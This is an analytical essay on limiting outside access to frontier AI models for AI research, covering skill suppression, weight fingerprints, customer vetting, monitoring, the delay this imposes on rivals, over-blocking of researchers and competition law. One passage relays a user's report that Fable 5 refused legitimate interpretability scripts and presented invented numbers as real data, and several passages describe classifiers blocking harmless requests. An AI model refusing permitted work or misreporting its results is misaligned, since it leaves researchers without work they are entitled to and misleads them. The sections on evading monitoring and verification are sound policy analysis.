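To enforce skill suppression, inspectors could try to make sure that chips run only approved models. Software can calculate a short fingerprint from a model's weights, and changing even one weight slightly changes the fingerprint. A chip could then block any model whose fingerprint wasn't on the approved list.

A chip that can prove which model it is running is hard to build, because its owner may want to deceive the inspectors and companies keep much of the relevant hardware and software secret. Scher compares the idea to digital rights management, the technology that film and software companies use against unauthorised copying, and notes its poor record.

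A fingerprint also identifies a model but doesn't show how capable it is, so someone has to test the model before approving it. Scher considers it currently infeasible to establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, and Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

One rule Scher considers would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score below some threshold on AI research tests. If inspectors could establish which data the developer used, they could measure how much of it was code. But a model trained under this rule would probably be bad at programming in general. Anthropic's limit on Fable 5.2 is much narrower and leaves the model useful to programmers, but inspectors would have no similarly simple quantity to measure.

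Inspectors could instead review the practice tasks to check that the developer didn't reward faster kernels. They would then need proof that the developer trained the model it put on sale on those tasks and no others. Researchers have proposed ways to connect a model to its training data, but Scher says these need more work before inspectors could rely on them.

Outsiders have some evidence that Anthropic held Fable 5.2 back, because METR tested an early version that was better at AI research. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and others tested the model before release, but Clubic reports that none of them reviewed the announcement or the system card. The public therefore has to rely mostly on Anthropic's claim that the limit left ordinary coding and AI research unaffected.

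More access would help, though it might not settle the matter. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR saw much more of this kind of evidence during its autumn assessment, but still found that much of what Anthropic later redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of information are missing.

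#### Does an unrestricted copy exist?

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, so inspectors could search a whole data centre and still not rule out a hidden copy.

A copy of a model is easier to find when someone is using it, because running it takes chips and electricity. Even so, Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge for verification. An intelligence agency might notice a secret project when human experts change jobs or disappear from conferences, but the project no longer needs many experts if an AI model can do most of the research by itself.

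People may therefore be more useful sources than chip measurements. Scher expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers a model for rewarding whistleblowers, pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than two billion dollars since 2010. An engineer who had seen an unfiltered copy could report it, provided she knew it was forbidden and trusted the authorities to protect her.

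For known companies, Scher also suggests full-time auditors, like the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. They could interview staff, follow new projects and compare the company's records with what its employees are doing. A cheaper option is to have at least five employees from different divisions sign statements that the company is following the rules, but Scher doesn't expect this to work against a highly competent adversary.

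Outsiders already know that Anthropic has unreleased models, so an inspector there would need to verify how the company uses them, for example whether they answer only requests from approved staff. The inspector could check access records to verify this, but proving that no other copy exists would require searching everywhere someone could keep a drive.

### Combining the two routes

A developer could suppress the skill in its public model, give vetted customers a stronger version, and monitor the use of both. Anthropic doesn't currently do this for AI development, since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same weights. To do so, it would need a second set of weights or a model with removable parts.

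Vetted customers might not need unrestricted use of the stronger version. Help Net Security reports that Claude Enterprise customers outside the Cyber Verification Program can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks their repair. A similar tool for AI development could check a safety lab's training code for errors without letting the lab ask the model for anything else. It would help find a bug that ruins an experiment, but would be less useful for designing a new training method.

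In the combined scheme, a weaker public model would limit the damage from false identities, resellers and disguised requests. A company that opened 1,000 fraudulent public accounts would still reach only the weaker model. Stolen public weights would also be less valuable. Vetting would offset the main disadvantage of suppression, because a hospital or safety laboratory could apply for the skill that the public model lacks.

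Monitoring could make it harder to compensate for the weaker model with repeated attempts. A rival that wants an excellent kernel from the public version may have to request hundreds of variations, which are much easier to notice than a single request. The developer could also watch the stronger version closely, since a few hundred vetted organisations are easier to investigate than millions of customers. If one of these organisations began sharing its access, a sudden change in its usage might reveal it.

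The combination also creates a risk that suppression alone avoids, because a wrong server setting could send public requests to the stronger of the two versions. The developer could reduce this risk by running the versions on separate servers and using fingerprints to check which weights each server loads. But the developer would then have another system to maintain, and outsiders would have more to verify.

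Several layers don't provide much protection if they share a weakness. Suppose each of three layers stops 90% of attempts. If they fail independently, only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. But if one attempt in 20 exploits a gap common to all three, at least one in 20 succeeds, however well the layers stop the others.

A gap in the developer's definition of restricted work could weaken both approaches, because the same company decides which skills to suppress, which customers to approve and what its monitors should look for. If it thinks of frontier development mainly as large training runs, it may overlook a small team's work on a new architecture in all three decisions. An outside group, preferably including people who have done this kind of research, could review the definition and suggest projects it fails to cover.

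None of the layers controls what happens to a kernel after a vetted customer receives it. A safety laboratory can publish the code, or an employee can take it to a rival.

Theft of the stronger model's weights would defeat all three layers, because the thieves could use the model's full skill on machines the developer can't monitor. Giving vetted customers access to the stronger model also requires the developer to run it on more servers than internal research alone would need. The developer could serve these customers from a few well-guarded data centres and accept slower answers, but this would still add outside connections to the model it most needs to protect.

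The developer can also exempt itself from every layer. Outside auditors could report such an exemption, but they would need authority over internal research as well as the models the company sells.

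## Would restricting outside access slow AI progress?

Even a perfectly enforced limit could fail to slow anyone down, because a customer that can't use one model will use another. If Anthropic blocks a company's request for a kernel and OpenAI's model writes one that is just as fast, the company loses only a few minutes. The effect of a restriction depends on the restricted model's uplift, which is how much faster the company works with it than with the best model it can still get. That substitute might be the fallback model that answers blocked requests, another company's model, an open-weight model or one the company built itself.

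### What a year's restriction costs a rival

Suppose a rival would progress 1.5 times as fast with the restricted model as with no AI help, and 1.3 times as fast with the substitute. In a year with the substitute, it does work that would take 15.6 months without AI. With the restricted model it would have done the same work in 10.4 months, so the restriction has cost it about 1.6 months of progress. In general:

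delay in months = 12 × (1 − pace with substitute ÷ pace with restricted model)

Someone who ignored the substitute would compare 1.5 with 1 and expect a delay of four months. Leaks and narrow filters reduce the figure further:

| Situation | Rival's pace | Delay after a year |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute exists | 1.0 | 4.0 months |
| The rival uses the substitute for everything | 1.3 | 1.6 months |
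| Half the lost speed leaks back through resellers and disguised requests | 1.4 | 0.8 months |
| The filter is narrow and removes only a quarter of the difference | 1.45 | 0.4 months |
| The substitute is equally good | 1.5 | none |

The narrow filter in the table is probably the closest to Anthropic's. A company that can't get help with distributed training can still use Claude to write its data pipeline, read its logs and fix its bugs.

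The delay also applies only to companies that would otherwise have used the restricted model. Suppose the leader has five rivals, and two have equally good models of their own. If the other three each lose 1.6 months, the average delay across all five is about one month. But the two strongest rivals lose no time, and they are the most likely to build the next frontier model.

These numbers grow if models become more useful for research. In the next table, the extra speed from both models doubles with each generation.

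| Generation | Pace with restricted model | Pace with substitute | Delay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 months |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 months |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 months |
| 4 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 months |

The delay approaches 4.8 months a year but never reaches it, because the substitute keeps improving too. If the substitute stayed at 1.3, perhaps because every other strong developer had adopted the same restriction, the delay in the fourth generation would be almost nine months. One developer's restriction therefore causes a much longer delay if the others adopt it too.

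The table doesn't account for the fact that each model helps develop the next. If a rival that relies on its own models finishes one of them late, it also gets its next research assistant late.

### How good are the substitutes?

For most companies, the best substitute for a closed model has been another closed model. On Epoch AI's capabilities index in May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. The uncertainty ranges of these scores overlap. A company that lost access to any one of the four could have switched to another and noticed little difference.

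Open-weight models were further behind. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on what the test measures. According to Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models*, the average lag was around three months in October 2025. In autumn 2026, open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity and by about seven months on a visual test about assembling furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

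Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, even unintentionally, so the lag on private benchmarks is probably the better guide to how far open models trail on unfamiliar research problems.

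A model can match an older one and still be well behind the best. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. Both scored about 51 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, but Fable 5, released that month, scored 60. When one company has just made a large jump, a lag measured this way understates what its rivals lose if they can't use the new model.

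None of these comparisons measures AI development work directly, but the substitutes are good enough for much of it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's models a commercial success. They contrasted this with DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025, which attracted enormous attention but, in their view, did no economically valuable work.

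#### What a lag of a few months means

A four-month lag matters more when models improve quickly. METR measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

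At that rate, a model four months behind has a time horizon of about 12 hours, one seven months behind about 7 hours, and one ten months behind about 4. A researcher with the ten-month-old model could still give it most of the same work, but she would have to divide a three-day job into half-day pieces and check each one. This would slow her down, but by much less than the sevenfold difference in time horizons.

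#### Who else restricts this work?

Anthropic restricts AI research assistance through both its filter and its training. OpenAI bans competing use in its terms, but a contract doesn't stop the model from answering. GPT-5.5 helped when METR asked it to speed up the training of a small language model. This is weak evidence about OpenAI's policy on frontier work, because a filter like Anthropic's might also have allowed such a small job.

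A developer of open-weight models could limit the skill only by suppressing it in training, and it would have little reason to do so if it wanted researchers to adopt its model. By the formula above, one equally good unrestricted model eliminates the delay for everyone who can use it.

A restriction can also move the work to places where it isn't monitored. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that people who lose access to AI models and have no supervised alternative turn to informal channels and to providers outside Western regulation. Gomes focuses mainly on limits on open-weight models and on countries with few chips, but the argument also fits a start-up that stops using Claude for its training code and switches to a model on its own servers. Anthropic can then no longer monitor the project or ask about it. Gomes expects supervised access to keep more of the activity visible,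 which is a reason to vet customers rather than simply block them.

### How much does AI speed up research?

The assumed paces of 1.5 and 1.3 are plausible, but nobody has measured either for a rival that uses Claude. The most careful experiments are already old. METR (2026) reported in February that AI tools had made experienced open-source programmers 19% slower in early 2025. In a later round, returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, making them about 1.2 times as fast, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because the experiment may have missed the programmers and tasks that AI helped most.

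Evidence from inside AI companies suggests larger effects but is harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July, METR (2026) concluded from this figure that individual researchers were plausibly more than twice as productive.

METR considered two explanations for the eightfold increase. Coding may have become at least 23 times as fast, with researchers spending most of the saved time on other work that now limits their progress. Or coding may have sped up less, but extra code may be so useful that researchers spend more of their time producing it. A restriction would matter less under the first explanation, because a rival limited by other work loses little by using a somewhat slower coding model.

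If a researcher spent half her time on code before using AI, a model that makes coding 12 times as fast speeds up her whole job by a factor of 1.85, and one that makes it 6 times as fast speeds it up by a factor of 1.71. If she uses the weaker model for a year, she falls behind by less than a month, even though her coding takes twice as long as it would with the stronger one.

Staff surveys are a poor substitute for such measurements. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish basic facts about its survey, such as the exact question and how long people spent answering it.

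OpenAI asked researchers a more informative question: what would they give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months? OpenAI reported that the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, 101 people took part.

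If a team's output were proportional to its size, a team willing to give up at most 40% of its staff to keep the agents would be working about 1.7 times as fast with them. If output were proportional to computing power, a team willing to give up at most 30% of its computing power would be working about 1.4 times as fast. These figures rest on researchers' opinions about a hypothetical trade, and they depend on which older tools the researchers imagined going back to. But the trade resembles a restriction, because the researchers had to compare having the best agents with losing them.

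The effect on finished models may be smaller. According to the Russian report, frontier models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimated from late 2024. That is an acceleration of about 17%, far below the near-doubling that METR found at Anthropic, though the 16.4-point and 14-point figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods. Epoch AI also found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, which is consistent with METR's caution about work that is harder to check.

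### Does computing power or labour set the pace?

If a company's research is limited more by chips than by ideas, better research assistance helps it less, and losing that assistance hurts it less. Economists model this by giving each input, here research labour and chips, a weight. If the restricted model would triple a rival's effective research labour and the model it uses instead only doubles it, the restriction would cut that labour by a third. How much this slows the rival's progress would depend on the weight given to labour.

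If labour alone determines the pace, a rival without access to the restricted model loses four months of progress a year. If labour and computing power count equally, the pace rises with the square root of labour, and the loss is 2.2 months. If labour has a weight of one fifth, the loss is less than a month. If every experiment needs a fixed number of chips and all the chips are busy, the loss is close to zero.

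Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI named computing power as a constraint that could tighten as others ease. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they had more capable agents and more chips by then, so the record doesn't show which mattered.

In its autumn assessment of Anthropic, however, METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power for training or experiments would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months, according to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz. METR wasn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis.

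The finding may not apply to the companies that a restriction affects. Anthropic has an enormous supply of chips, and a smaller rival might run out much sooner. If so, losing the same help would matter less to the rival than to Anthropic.

Kernels and training infrastructure are an exception, because better ones get more work out of the same chips. The kernel in the earlier example shortened a training run by 10%, which has about the same effect as adding 11% more chips. A company with few chips would therefore be hurt most by losing help with this work. Anthropic's filter and the training limit on Fable 5.2 both focus on it, so the argument that chips are the real constraint is weaker against these restrictions than against a ban on help with ordinary code.

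The NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest that METR adapted to test Opus 5.5, shows how much faster a model can be trained on the same hardware with better methods. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps. Gains on small models often don't carry over to frontier models, and few frontier runs start out as inefficient, but even a small part of a 33-fold gain would be valuable.

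METR used the contest to compare the cost of human and AI research in dollars, counting labour, experiments and the agents' running costs. People needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human research would have gained roughly 4%. Opus 4.8 was Fable 5's original fallback, so a customer who had counted on Fable 5 for this kind of work could have lost nearly all of the benefit, at least until a competitor released something better.

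Labour and computing power are also becoming harder to separate, because agents run on chips. In October OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. When a company buys Claude's help, the work runs on hardware that Anthropic supplies or rents. If the company has to run an open-weight model on its own machines instead, it may have to use chips that would otherwise run its experiments. A restriction can therefore leave a rival with less computing power for experiments, even if the substitute is as capable as Claude.

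Choosing what to work on may limit research more than either input does. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models, although one pretraining specialist said an agent had suggested important ones. As long as people supply most of the key ideas, a rival with good researchers keeps its most valuable resource when it loses access to Claude.

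### Does the progress just move to the leader?

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that the Fable 5 filter would hinder others while Anthropic kept using the model for its own frontier research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes him as concluding, "This means the AI frontier advances, & power imbalance increases."

Howard is right about the frontier. When the most capable model yet arrives depends on the company that builds it, and restricting customers takes nothing away from that company. A restriction could delay the model only indirectly. It might hold back a rival that would otherwise have overtaken the leader or published an idea the leader needed, or it might reduce the competitive pressure on the leader. These effects are real but probably small, because the companies with the best chance of overtaking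 Anthropic have strong models of their own.

A restriction can do more to delay when many companies have such a model. Suppose ten companies would reach a dangerous level of ability within a year of the leader, and half of them depend on the leader's models for their research. If those five each lose a month or two, governments and safety researchers have slightly longer to learn from the first few models before the rest arrive. That is a modest benefit, and it isn't what people usually mean by slowing AI progress.

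The best reply to Howard is that a company with a larger lead can be more careful without losing it. Suppose the leader wants to spend two months testing a new model before its researchers use it. It would lose first place if its nearest rival were one month behind, but would stay ahead if the rival were three months behind. An extra 1.6 months of lead would more than cover OpenAI's two pauses in 2026, which totaled about 26 days.

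People at a leading company can sincerely want a slowdown and still go faster, because a company that expects to be overtaken has a reason to put off the caution it favours. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had described how it was speeding up its research just as its chief scientist set out the growing dangers and hoped that the industry would slow down.

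But the restriction widens the leader's lead over more distant competitors, not over the closest one. Suppose the second company is one month behind the leader and uses its own models, while the third is five months behind and relies on the leader's. After a year of restriction, the third is 6.6 months behind, and the second is still one month behind. The leader still has only one month to spare, because the second company is its closest competitor.

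An agreement with that second company would give the leader more time than any filter. In autumn 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it. If the strongest developers slowed down together, restricting access could become more useful because companies outside the agreement would find it harder to catch up.

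#### How to tell whether a leader uses its lead for caution

The clearest evidence would be a numerical promise made in advance. For example, a company could commit to spending half of any lead beyond three months on safety work before it trains the next model, and let an outside evaluator estimate the lead. Without such a promise, the company can always say that its lead is still too small to spend on safety work.

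If a company uses its lead to slow down, its measured pace of research should fall, or at least stop rising, as the lead grows. METR has shown that an outsider with enough access can estimate this pace. So far the evidence is unfavourable, because Anthropic's research was still speeding up in October, four months after the company introduced its filter. That doesn't refute the argument, since the filter may have added hardly anything to Anthropic's lead over its closest rivals.

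Spending on safety is weaker evidence. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, through new hires and researchers who moved from other areas, but much of the growth came after the hacking incident in July. This growth shows that a company can redirect its researchers after a scare, but not that it would do so because it is ahead.

A company's behaviour at its own thresholds would be better evidence of its willingness to slow down. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic planned to make its models harder to steal and start monitoring its AI development closely before it reached its threshold for accelerated progress. If a leading company reached such a threshold with this work unfinished, and stopped until an outside reviewer confirmed that it was done, it would be giving up part of its lead for safety.

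## Who bears the cost of restricted access?

Anthropic aimed its filter at rivals, but safety researchers, academics and medical scientists write much of the same code. A small laboratory may lose more from a block than a rival that has its own strong model. Most of the public complaints date from the first two days, when users could only guess whether the hidden filter affected them. The table lists those fears separately from what users and testers have reported.

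| Group | Fears in June 2026 | Reported effects |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Worse help with training methods and interpretability | Unconfirmed complaints about interpretability work |
| Academics and open-model builders | Loss of the best research tool, unreliable measurements | A visible switch to Opus 4.8 during work on a machine-learning paper; many blocked test questions, mostly in science and cybersecurity |
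| Scientists who build AI for medicine | No help with AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease | Many blocks on professional biology, from a separate filter |
| Commercial rivals | Slower progress, a wider gap behind the leader | Little public evidence |

Very few of the reported blocks clearly came from the filter on AI development.

### Safety researchers

Some safety research requires training new models. Anyone who repeats the experiments in *Deep Ignorance* needs a pretraining pipeline, which Anthropic listed in June as an example of restricted work. mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that such a pipeline is a data loader and a way to divide the data among machines. A filter can't use either to distinguish a small experiment from a frontier system.

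Researchers in interpretability, who study what happens inside a model, were also worried. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* lists one of them, Nick Cammarata, among those who hesitated to use Fable 5. Latent Space's *Open Models, Model Labs vs Agent Labs, and What's Untrainable* (2026) relays a more serious complaint from a Reddit user who had asked Fable 5 to analyse another model's weights and activations. The user said it refused to write the scripts and presented numbers it had made up as if they came from the data. Invented data could do more harm than a refusal, because a researcher might publish them. But language models also invent results when no filter is involved, so the filter may not have caused this.

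Most safety research should fall outside the scope Anthropic has stated. Interpretability researchers usually examine a finished model on a few chips, which doesn't require distributed training. Anthropic's current list of examples also no longer includes pretraining pipelines. The burden probably falls on the few safety groups that train large models themselves.

The filter could also slow safety research relative to the rest of the field. If an outside safety group loses a month of work while Anthropic's research on stronger models continues at full speed, the group falls further behind the models it is trying to make safe.

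### Academics and open-model builders

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, called the hidden limits "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety", Goldman reported. He accepted that they would affect few users, but argued in the newsletter that those few include the people who study AI and spread knowledge of it outside the largest companies, and that the technology's safety depends on them. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic doesn't refute this, because a group can account for very little traffic and still do much of the independent research.

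Lambert also asked why Anthropic hadn't simply used a classifier that downgrades AI research requests. Anthropic then did so. In a note added on 11 June, Lambert welcomed the quick change but said it didn't fully restore the lost trust.

The fallback model reduces the damage from a mistaken block. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported being switched to Opus 4.8, with a notice, after asking Fable 5 to check and repair the mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint. This is ordinary scholarship and seems well outside the restriction's stated scope. But the commenter found Opus 4.8's work so good that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

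Independent testers have recorded the effects of Fable 5's safeguards more systematically, though mostly on questions unrelated to AI development. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions, the score was 93.18%, the second best of all models. When Vals AI counted each block as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, in 94th place. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered about 38% of the questions. The filters blocked many harmless questions, but users whose blocked questions went to Opus 4.8 lost very little on this test.

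Testers lost more on longer tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, which tests agents on lengthy assignments, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did by itself and 17.6% of those on which a safeguard handed work to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the safeguard may not explain the whole gap. Another tester, the ARC Prize Foundation, declined to run its verified evaluation because it didn't want its private questions in Anthropic's 30-day record.

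Open-model builders are a harder case than academics, because if a team uses Claude's best help to build a strong open-weight model, every other developer can use the result, including careless ones. Anthropic's filter exists to prevent that kind of acceleration. Lambert thinks that no single private company will keep control of such a powerful technology for long, and that an open ecosystem is safer. A more accurate filter wouldn't resolve this disagreement, which is about whether wide access is itself dangerous.

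### Scientists who build AI for medicine

Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, imagined Fable 5 apologising to people working on AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease for becoming "a bit dumb". In another post that Goldman quotes, Neyshabur argued that concentrating these abilities "fundamentally slows scientific and technological progress".

These posts expressed fear of the hidden policy but did not describe a blocked project. A hospital that uses ordinary graphics chips to train a model to read scans should rarely trigger the filter on AI development. Medical scientists have had far more trouble with the biology filter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" in June triggered a downgrade to Opus 4.8. Anthropic fixed that case within a day or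 so. When it later announced Fable 5's return, it explained that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and that it had made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic has offered scientists some compensation, including up to $50,000 in credits for research projects, though the same announcement kept biologists and chemists on Opus models for the time being. Life science organisations can now apply for access to Mythos. Suppose a cancer research group trains a model of proteins on 500 unusual chips. The life sciences programme can relax the filter on the group's biology questions, but nothing comparable exists for its questions about running the chips together.

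Defenders of the filter compare releasing the filtered model with releasing nothing. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggested that people would have been excited if Anthropic had called the model an early, limited version of Mythos. By that comparison, the cancer group lost nothing, since it could still use Opus 4.8 for whatever Fable 5 refused. However, Anthropic could probably have released the model without the filter on AI development.

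### Rivals, and a leader that exempts itself

Jeremy Howard proposed the opposite of Anthropic's policy. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his suggestion that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else gets access. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote.

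Howard's rule would keep any one company from getting far ahead, but progress might continue quite quickly. The second-best company could use the leader's model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier. It would then be the leader and have to stop, and the first company could use the new model to overtake it again.

Howard may mainly want a balance of power. In the same thread, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Howard opposed slowing down AI that improves itself and wanted to open it up to as many people as possible. Howard's rule was that a company that says it favours a slowdown should start by restricting itself if it has the best model, and Anthropic's filter does not meet that standard.

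The main objection to Howard's rule is that it would give the best research tool to developers with the weakest safeguards. Anthropic was particularly concerned about foreign adversaries. Its spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and that Claude's safeguards stop it from helping adversaries optimise their own chips. Mowshowitz thought this was a good reason for a technical filter, since adversaries ignore contracts and replace banned accounts.

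This concern may explain why Anthropic restricts kernels for "certain non-standard chips". If so, the restriction also burdens companies that don't compete with Anthropic. A European start-up that designs a chip for medical scanners might trigger the filter more often than an American AI company that trains on ordinary graphics chips.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objects that a few people at Anthropic decided almost overnight to put AI research in the same category as bioweapons and cyberattacks. It also argues that if the model does speed up research, keeping it from others makes it harder for them to catch up, which leaves the same few people with more power over the next decision. Unrestricted access could also concentrate power, for instance in an authoritarian state, but that is a stronger reason to deny help to particular states than to universities.

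### A company that judges its own case

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the original plan "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI. He also wrote that it "massively and profoundly raises the status" of the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. If a company makes a safety argument that also protects its sales, people have more reason to distrust its other safety arguments, including the sound ones.

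Ball's criticism became much milder after the reversal. As Mowshowitz summarised it, Ball thought Anthropic should have known better but had corrected its mistake quickly, and he thought its other restrictions were crude but basically necessary.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting access. Goldman noted that it launched Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing for a stock market listing, and investors presumably do not want customers to use Claude to build a competitor. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post suggested that Anthropic may also want to protect trade secrets, which the model could reveal to anyone who asked about training if it had been trained on internal documents. That is speculation, but a filter would protect such secrets whether or not accelerating AI research is dangerous.

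Two of Anthropic's judgements in the June system card show how the conflict of interest can work. The company concluded that Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, had not reached the threshold for accelerated AI research in its safety policy, but was good enough at AI research to justify restricting customers. Mowshowitz saw a tension between these conclusions. They can both be right, since a model that falls far short of doubling the pace of research may still help a rival. But both suited Anthropic, and nobody outside the company had the authority to overrule either.

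Anthropic loses sales when it blocks paying customers, and it made Fable 5.2 less attractive to engineers by limiting its kernel writing. This is some evidence that its motives weren't purely commercial. Mowshowitz considers it legitimate to want to protect a product from competitors, and thinks Anthropic had both commercial and safety motives. That mixture is still a problem for customers who have lost access, because the two motives call for different exemptions.

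### Which remedies exist?

Anthropic has adopted parts of several possible remedies for wrongly blocked users, but it makes nearly all the decisions itself.

| Remedy | What exists for AI development requests | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Examples of restricted work on Anthropic's help pages | Exact definitions, size limits and false-alarm rates |
| Appeals | Feedback on blocks; Anthropic's own review of bans, warnings and paused organisations | A reviewer outside the company |
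| Outside auditors | METR and others test the models | A public audit of whom the filter blocks |
| Exemptions for safety work | No application process | A programme like those for cybersecurity and biology |
| Decisions by a public body | None, though US officials have intervened over cybersecurity | A body with authority over these restrictions |

Published criteria would help even without the other remedies. If Anthropic stated that it allows projects below a certain number of chip-days, a university could plan its work before paying for it. But a rival that knew the precise limit could stay just below it, so Anthropic might publish the rule while keeping secret some technical details of the filter meant to enforce it.

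Users can send feedback when the filter wrongly blocks a request, but Anthropic doesn't promise them a decision. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* describes a formal appeal only for more serious measures, such as a ban. The company's own Safeguards team handles those appeals, and the page warns of longer response times than normal.

An outside auditor could estimate the share of wrong blocks to within about five percentage points by judging a random sample of just 400 blocked requests against the published rule. The auditor could also check whether the filter blocks small laboratories more often than Anthropic's business partners for the same kind of work. The audit would require customers' consent or strict confidentiality, because the sample would contain their code.

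An exemption would be more useful to safety researchers than having to appeal every block. Anthropic may already have the beginnings of one. Its help page for Opus 5.5 says the company considers "account trust signals" as it refines its safeguards, but doesn't explain what they are or how a researcher could earn them.

A public body wouldn't share Anthropic's commercial interest, but it would have its own interests. The US order of June 2026, for example, made no exception for foreign safety researchers. Governments have also been unclear about their procedures. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, it called this a "short-term step" and asked for a clearer approvals process, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

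Amodei called for stronger public oversight in the same week as the dispute over Fable 5, and his company proposed letting the government block unsafe releases. Latent Space noted the contrast with the company's private controls. The proposal concerned models too dangerous to release, so it wouldn't necessarily give a blocked researcher anywhere to complain.

### One company refusing, or several agreeing to refuse

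Competition law treats a company that decides alone to turn away a rival very differently from several companies that agree to do so. In the United States, a company may generally choose its customers, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1919, but a company with monopoly power has less freedom. In 1951 the Court ruled against the *Lorain Journal*, a dominant Ohio newspaper that refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station.

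It would be hard to argue that Anthropic had a monopoly in May 2026, when four companies' best models scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index. The claim would be easier to make against a developer whose model stayed far ahead of every substitute for years, especially if it also had most of the customers.

An agreement between competitors is much riskier, even if none of them has a monopoly. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decide independently to block help with distributed training. A start-up that loses access to all three probably has no case. If the companies had agreed on the policy, the start-up could sue them for a group boycott, even if the filters were identical.

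A safety motive doesn't necessarily make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule that barred American engineers from competing on price. Their professional society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had chosen competition, and an industry can't decide for itself that competition is harmful.

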